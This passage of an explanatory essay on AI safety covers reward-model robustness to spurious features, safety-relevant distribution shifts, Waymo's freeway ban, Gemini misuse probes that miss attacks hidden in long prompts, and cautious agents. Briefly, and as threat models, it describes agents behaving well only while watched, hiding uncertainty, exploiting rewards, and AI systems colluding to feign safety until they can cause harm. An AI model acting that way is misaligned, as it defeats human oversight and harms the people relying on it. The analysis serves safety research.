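4. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original list from both parts, so that the encoder cannot simply throw information away.
5. Penalties limit how much information each part can carry.

The table gives results on datasets that were not used in training. GoalRM trains its internal features to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and InfoRM limits how much information its features carry. The first three numeric columns show how often each reward model picked the better answer. The last shows how often a language model trained with that reward model solved maths problems.

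| Reward model | Maths | Dialogue | Dialogue with misleading phrase | Trained model's maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 60.7% | 56.9% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best in every column, but GoalRM achieved most of the same improvement in the last column without splitting anything. InfoRM collapsed in that column at least partly because the language model trained with it often failed to give a final answer in the required format.

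#### The tests on phrasing and length

Yang and colleagues put the misleading phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they chose the answers independently, then in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one. In the test, the phrase was equally common in good and bad answers. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the phrase lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Two methods that explicitly targeted the phrase, ODIN and a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, also did worse than CausalRM.

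In what Yang and colleagues call a test of sycophancy, the phrase is a fixed string of words at the start of an answer. It contains no flattery or agreement with the user's opinions, and it is much easier to isolate than a tendency to tell people they are right.

They grouped preferred maths solutions by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the discrepancy penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, even though the other two methods explicitly targeted length. Baseline models gave lower rewards to longer solutions here, the reverse of the usual length bias.

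A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass this test perfectly, so we also need to check that CausalRM responds to changes that matter. When Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered its reward 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary model and 29% for InfoRM.

#### Why the split is not guaranteed

It is less clear why CausalRM works, because its training objective does not distinguish real signs of quality from spurious ones, and both predict preferences in the training data. If longer answers usually win, the adversary can use length to predict preferences, so the encoder has to remove length from the non-causal part. The reward would then fit the data better if length moved into the causal part, which should exclude it.

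Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable under certain conditions, including several environments in which the spurious features vary and a causal part whose distribution is the same in all of them. But the training procedure does not use environment labels and has no term that enforces this invariance.

The information penalties may explain much of the success. On the phrase test, removing the adversary lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 67.3%. Removing both information penalties lowered it to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

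### Who decides what should not count

Neither method requires a list of spurious features, which is an advantage over methods that target only length or one known phrase. But both still depend on a judgment about what makes an answer good. Crome has a language model make this judgment for each question, while in CausalRM it is implicit in the training data and in the tests that researchers choose.

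Which features a model should ignore depends on the task. Srivastava and colleagues generally describe length and formatting as spurious, but in their worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the language model lists format and conciseness among the qualities that should count. This is sensible, because an answer without a table would ignore the request. The same table would be of little use to someone listening to a voice assistant.

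Length is harder because extra words can be padding or needed detail. Suppose half of all answers contain two useful points in 100 words and the other half contain five useful points in 250 words. If the true reward is the number of useful points, length predicts it perfectly, although nobody values length itself. There are two different requirements we could impose:

- **The reward is unrelated to length.** The short and long answers must then get the same average score, so the reward model can no longer give credit for the three extra points.
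- **The reward stays the same when only padding changes.** The longer answers can still score higher because they contain more useful points.

Developers usually want the second. It matches Crome's formal assumption that spurious features do not matter once we know the question and the relevant qualities. CausalRM's stated goal is a reward that is independent of the non-causal factors, which is closer to the first if length counts as one of those factors. This does little harm in the maths test, where the preferred solutions are all correct, but Yang and colleagues did not run the length test on dialogue, where longer answers may really be more helpful.

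*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise concludes that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real information. It cites evidence that an ordinary reward model's scores rise little after about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which fits the idea that each extra word tends to add less information.

Agreement with the user has the same ambiguity. If a user correctly says that 7 × 8 is 56, a good response agrees. A reward model should ignore agreement only after accounting for whether the user is right, and that requires a way to determine the correct answer.

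Even a sensible list of qualities can produce bad training pairs. In the global warming example, the language model generated a note that leaving out essential details "increases Conciseness". If it followed this note when improving an answer's conciseness, Crome would train the reward model to prefer an answer with essential details missing. Human reviewers could catch such mistakes by checking a sample of pairs, but they would also need to know what users wanted.

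### Spurious features nobody anticipated

The best evidence about unseen features is Crome's result on reWordBench, where it beat RRM on 21 of 23 types of change without training on any of them. But researchers still thought of these changes in advance, and Srivastava and colleagues say that robustness to very different spurious features remains an open empirical question.

Training pushes a language model toward whatever earns a high score, so the model may find features that no researcher would think to test. Srivastava and colleagues tested a mild version of this pressure, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. As N rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, so Crome reduced the increase but did not eliminate it. Full reinforcement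 learning, which can make very rare answers common, applies much stronger pressure.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model with CausalRM and another with the ordinary reward model. On new dialogue datasets, an AI judge preferred the first model's responses in 51% of comparisons and the second's in 16%, with ties in the rest. Two other AI judges gave similar results. But AI judges may favor the same styles, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model trained with CausalRM had stopped exploiting style.

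*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. It cites an experiment in which a policy trained to exploit only length also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit only sycophancy also gave longer answers. The link between the two varies with the data, however. In a different dataset, answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty might have favoured them.

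A more demanding test would be to train a language model on the reward model's scores and then have people look for features that had become more common in its answers. Matched pairs of answers could show whether the reward model was right to reward those features. To test length, the longer answer would contain padding in some pairs and needed detail in others. A reward model that always favours longer answers would fail on the pairs with padding, and one that ignores length and the content that comes with it would fail on the pairs with needed detail.

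## Shifts that matter for safety when average error does not change

A shift can break a safety requirement without changing a model's average error. Suppose a triage model decides which of a hospital's 10,000 patients a month need urgent care. It gets 500 wrong both before and after a shift, so its error rate stays at 5%. The table shows three ways the hospital could still have become more dangerous.

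| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the errors affect | 10 errors in a group of 200 patients | 80 errors in the same group |
| How serious the errors are | 1 missed heart attack | 20 missed heart attacks |
| Whether a second model makes the same errors | Both models are wrong about 25 patients | Both models are wrong about 500 patients |

In the first row, the group's error rate rises from 5% to 40%, but the average stays the same because everyone else's rate falls from 5% to 4.3%. In the second row, the average hides the change in harm because 0-1 loss counts all errors equally. A loss function that counted a missed heart attack as 1,000 ordinary errors would show harm rising about fourteenfold.

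In the third row, a second model, also with a 5% error rate, checks every patient. If the two models' errors are independent, both are wrong about 5% of 5% of the patients, or 25. If a shift makes them fail on the same patients, the second model catches none of the first model's errors, even though neither model's error rate has changed.

An agent can also pursue the wrong aim competently. The CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right looked nearly perfect as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. If one level in 10,000 had put the coin elsewhere, the agent's average reward would hardly have changed. That mistake loses one coin in a video game, but a similar mistake could do enormous harm if the agent controlled something important.

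Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* mentions an accident in an unusual situation. American crash investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

### How many clean cases can rule out a rare failure

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the probability of seeing n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, we need enough clean cases to make this probability at most 5%:

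(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is about 3/p

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases, and if two fail, it rises to about 63,000. The 600 labeled cases that can measure average error to within five points would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 200, even if none of them failed.

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample and that someone would recognise a failure in any of them. It also applies only to the distribution that the cases came from, so the developer must start counting again after a new shift. Some of the old evidence is still usable if the developer can justify stronger assumptions. For example, if no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, and the system fails on each kind as often as before, the failure rate can be at most 3 in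 10,000. Unfamiliar kinds of case violate the first of these two assumptions, and a changed relation between inputs and outputs can violate the second.

A serious weakness can already exist before a shift and go undetected in 30,000 cases without a failure. Suppose 1% of those cases, or 300, involved patients who spoke through an interpreter. Those 300 cases show only that the failure rate for such patients is below about 1%. If the hospital then opens a clinic where half of the patients need an interpreter, the overall failure rate there could be as high as 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% limit.

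### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it recorded 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer injury crashes.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events behind the decision. On November 5, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

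The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways for a comparison. It also counts only crashes with injuries, and according to Waymo the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If a car drives through a closure and happens to miss the workers, the injury rate stays the same, but the car has broken a requirement meant to protect them.

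There was also little reason to expect the same reduction on freeways. Intersections account for 389 of the 841 crashes Waymo's cars avoided relative to the human benchmark, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. The reduction in rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road, was 48%.

Even on surface streets, the result depends on what counts as a crash and which human drivers are used for comparison. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports figures from a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

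| City | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Reduction in crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

Both analyses favour Waymo in these three cities, but San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three in Waymo's analysis and the smallest in the other. Companies must report driverless crashes under different rules from those for human drivers, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that a fair comparison requires laborious adjustments.

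Waymo does not report a separate result for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would need about 300 million miles without any to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and more if even one occurred. The company also pools results from all its software versions, since dividing the data would make the estimates less precise. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but the pooled results cannot show whether the latest version has introduced a rare failure.

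A test of the freeway problem should count closures, because most miles of driving don't include one. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. If the standard were fewer than one incursion per 1,000 closures, about 3,000 encounters without an incursion would be enough. These encounters would have to include the kinds of closure the cars mishandled before. Waymo can collect them at lower risk because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

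### Long conversations and Gemini's misuse detectors

Language models can fail after changes that seem just as ordinary. Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks before its Gemini models answered them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes these numbers.

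The next table shows the share of attacks that four classifiers missed. In the long prompts, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of computer code. In the multi-turn conversations, the user began with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually became malicious. The last column is a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Multi-turn | Overall error |
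|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Plain probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 2.4% |
| New probe, trained without long prompts | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 9% | 6% | 14% | 2.0% |

The plain probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts, yet its overall error was only 3.5%. Attacks are rare among real requests, so Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests much more weight than missed attacks. Their formula uses weights of 50 and 5, but the published totals match weights of 50 and 2. With weights of 50 and 2, missing every attack in long prompts would add just 1.8 percentage points to the overall error. With the stated weights, the plain probe's overall error would be about 7.3%.

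The plain probe fails on long prompts because it takes a weighted average over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, and the probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request has 99% of the weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, it has 9%, and the harmless code determines most of the score.

The new probe averages the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer lower the request's score, but a long prompt has more stretches that can cause a false alarm. The new probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while the plain probe flagged none. A third design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82%.

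Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, even though the probes' training data included them. The plain probe missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. That was a smaller share than it missed without the disguise. A developer might well have expected jailbreaks to do the most damage.

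Attackers can also cause a shift. If 1% of attacks use long prompts, the plain probe misses about 11% of short and long attacks combined. Once attackers learn that long prompts work and use them half the time, it misses 49%. The probe's error rate on each type of prompt stays the same, and its average error over all requests would barely change because attacks are such a small share of traffic.

Training a model to behave well raises a similar problem, because good behaviour on one test may not carry over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving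 advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. An improved test score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the training cases closely resembled the test.

### Does it help to call these failures distribution shift?

The real world shifts all the time, so one could object that the concept of distribution shift explains very little. A model might stay in the same environment throughout training and become more intelligent, until it realises that it could turn against its developers. In their ancestral environment, humans developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species, and then used those skills to transform that environment. In both cases, the danger comes from how the agent thinks, and any shift is a consequence of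 that thinking.

The reply is that both cases still fit a useful division. If a model misbehaves after training, either it behaved that way during training and nobody recognised the harm, or training did not include similar enough situations. Evidence that an earlier version of the model was safe gives little reason to trust a more capable later one. Human circumstances did change, and an imagined overseer who wanted to protect other animals could have tested people in new conditions beforehand or kept them in conditions like the old ones.

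If "shift" covers every situation that training missed, almost any catastrophe involves a shift by definition, because developers would not knowingly deploy a system that had caused one in training. Blaming the catastrophe on shift would then be like blaming human violence on the fact that many people now live far from where our species evolved, which is true of many violent people but does not explain their violence.

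I think the objection is right that distribution shift doesn't *explain* such failures, though the concept can still help find them. Knowing that the data changed doesn't explain why Gemini's plain probe failed, but if its developers know that it misses attacks in long prompts, they know what to test and have some idea how to redesign it. The division in the reply is useful for the same reason, since failures that nobody recognised call for better evaluation, while situations missing from training call for more varied training or a restricted deployment.

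Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical distribution shift, because an agent may behave well only while people are watching. Researchers can test for this difference in behaviour without first identifying the agent's "true" goal. Plaut also accepts that some failures don't fit the framework. For example, a rare failure could already have been present in the original environment, or several agents that are each safe alone could cause harm together.

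### Detecting uncertainty and acting cautiously

Developers cannot list every relevant shift in advance, so Plaut proposes training agents to notice unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help. For example, suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients, and one day a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. Training with vases would solve this problem, but there will always be other objects missing from the training data.

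Constant human supervision becomes impractical with many robots, and people may react too slowly. A second AI system supervising the robot could misjudge the vase too. Plaut therefore wants the robot to ask for supervision when it needs it and to take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives.

It is hard to determine when an agent should ask for help. Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand over control to an expert for the rest of a level. Established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

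Two simple rules did best. One was to ask when the agent gave no action a high probability, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second works because an agent that runs past the coin stays in the level longer. With a 1% probability per step, it has a 39% chance of asking at least once in a successful level of 50 steps and a 95% chance in a failed one of 300 steps. Plaut acknowledges that this rule would not help if pursuing the wrong goal caused harm immediately.

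Language models may give more useful signals of their own uncertainty. In a study of 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found that answers given a higher probability were more likely to be correct. This held even for chat models whose probabilities were inaccurate. A model that gave all its correct answers a probability of 0.9 and all its wrong ones 0.8 would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly. More capable models separated right from wrong answers better.

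Plaut and colleagues tested caution in longer tasks by giving 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers. Some prompts mentioned that the model could quit, and others also listed situations in which it must quit. Another language model scored the models' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
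| The model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

These are good results for a few extra sentences. (Plaut writes that the longer prompt also reduced helpfulness less than the shorter one did, but on average it reduced helpfulness more.) The experiment did not include a prompt that told the models to be careful without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may come from the general reminder about safety. An average safety score could also rise while the worst outcomes stayed as bad as before.

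Two theorems support the approach under strong assumptions. Trial and error alone cannot be safe when mistakes are permanent. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to no reward forever, an agent that can tell them apart only by trying them may lose all future reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that can ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations can nearly match the mentor's performance, while the rate at which it asks falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and that what it has learned carries over between similar ones.

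The guarantee applies to the average shortfall per step. If the total shortfall equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, it would be 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. One very harmful mistake could still account for that entire total. The theorem does rule out a fixed chance of permanent ruin, because the expected shortfall from ruin would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

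The other theorem covers agents without a mentor, which can either act or choose a safe option with zero reward. The agent first acts in slightly unfamiliar situations, where mistakes do little harm, and gradually learns how far its skills extend. This requires rewards to change gradually as situations become less familiar. A measure of similarity based on appearance could badly violate this assumption, because a closed freeway lane may look like an open one apart from a few cones.

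There may also be no safe option. A coffee robot can stop moving, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. Waymo's cars can contact a human for help in unusual situations, but this works only if the car detects that the situation is unusual.

The Gemini study includes a practical version of asking for help, in which the probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although these results were highly uncertain. The arrangement still misses any attack that the probe confidently gives a low score, because the probe doesn't pass it on. Plaut acknowledges a related limit, that a misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut presents the proposal as a way to help train agents that want guidance about their goals, not as a way to catch agents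 that already have the wrong ones.

### Staged deployment

Developers can also limit the size of each shift through staged deployment, expanding a system's use in small steps so that it never faces conditions very different from those in which they last evaluated it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* (2024) that how well this works depends on whether failures are correlated.

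Suppose three safeguards each fail independently in 1% of cases, and an accident requires all three to fail together. The chance of an accident is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a new stage raises each failure rate to 2%, accidents become eight times as likely but are still very rare. The developers have a good chance of noticing that each safeguard's failure rate has doubled, and they can stop before the rates reach 10%, when one case in a thousand would lead to an accident.

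If a system's preferences might drift the longer it runs, Clymer and colleagues suggest increasing its running time slowly and watching for a steady rise in bad behaviour. Even if people could not reliably recognise that behaviour, they might notice AI systems accusing one another of it more often.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands in steps, with trials on closed courses followed by phased tests on public roads. Its driverless freeway service was available in only five of its 15 areas. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the service after making corrections, but the problem returned in November. Staged deployment gave Waymo and the regulator a chance to act before anyone was hurt in a closure, but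 the first correction was not enough, and Waymo should have had stronger evidence for it before resuming the service.

Correlated failures can occur without such warnings. Suppose a new condition that occurs in one case in 10,000 disables all three safeguards at once. Each safeguard's failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.01%, too little to notice, but accidents become about 100 times as likely. The three Waymo cars that entered the same closure may be a mild real example, because cars with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake. If each car had a separate 1% chance of making that mistake, all three would make it once in a million such encounters.

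The most worrying case for Clymer and colleagues is a group of AI systems that pretend to be safe until they have a good chance of succeeding at something harmful. They would behave well at every stage that offered no such chance, so even a careful count of failures would not expose them. When the chance came, they might act together. Smaller stages would limit how many systems could act then, and with what access, but would not expose them earlier.
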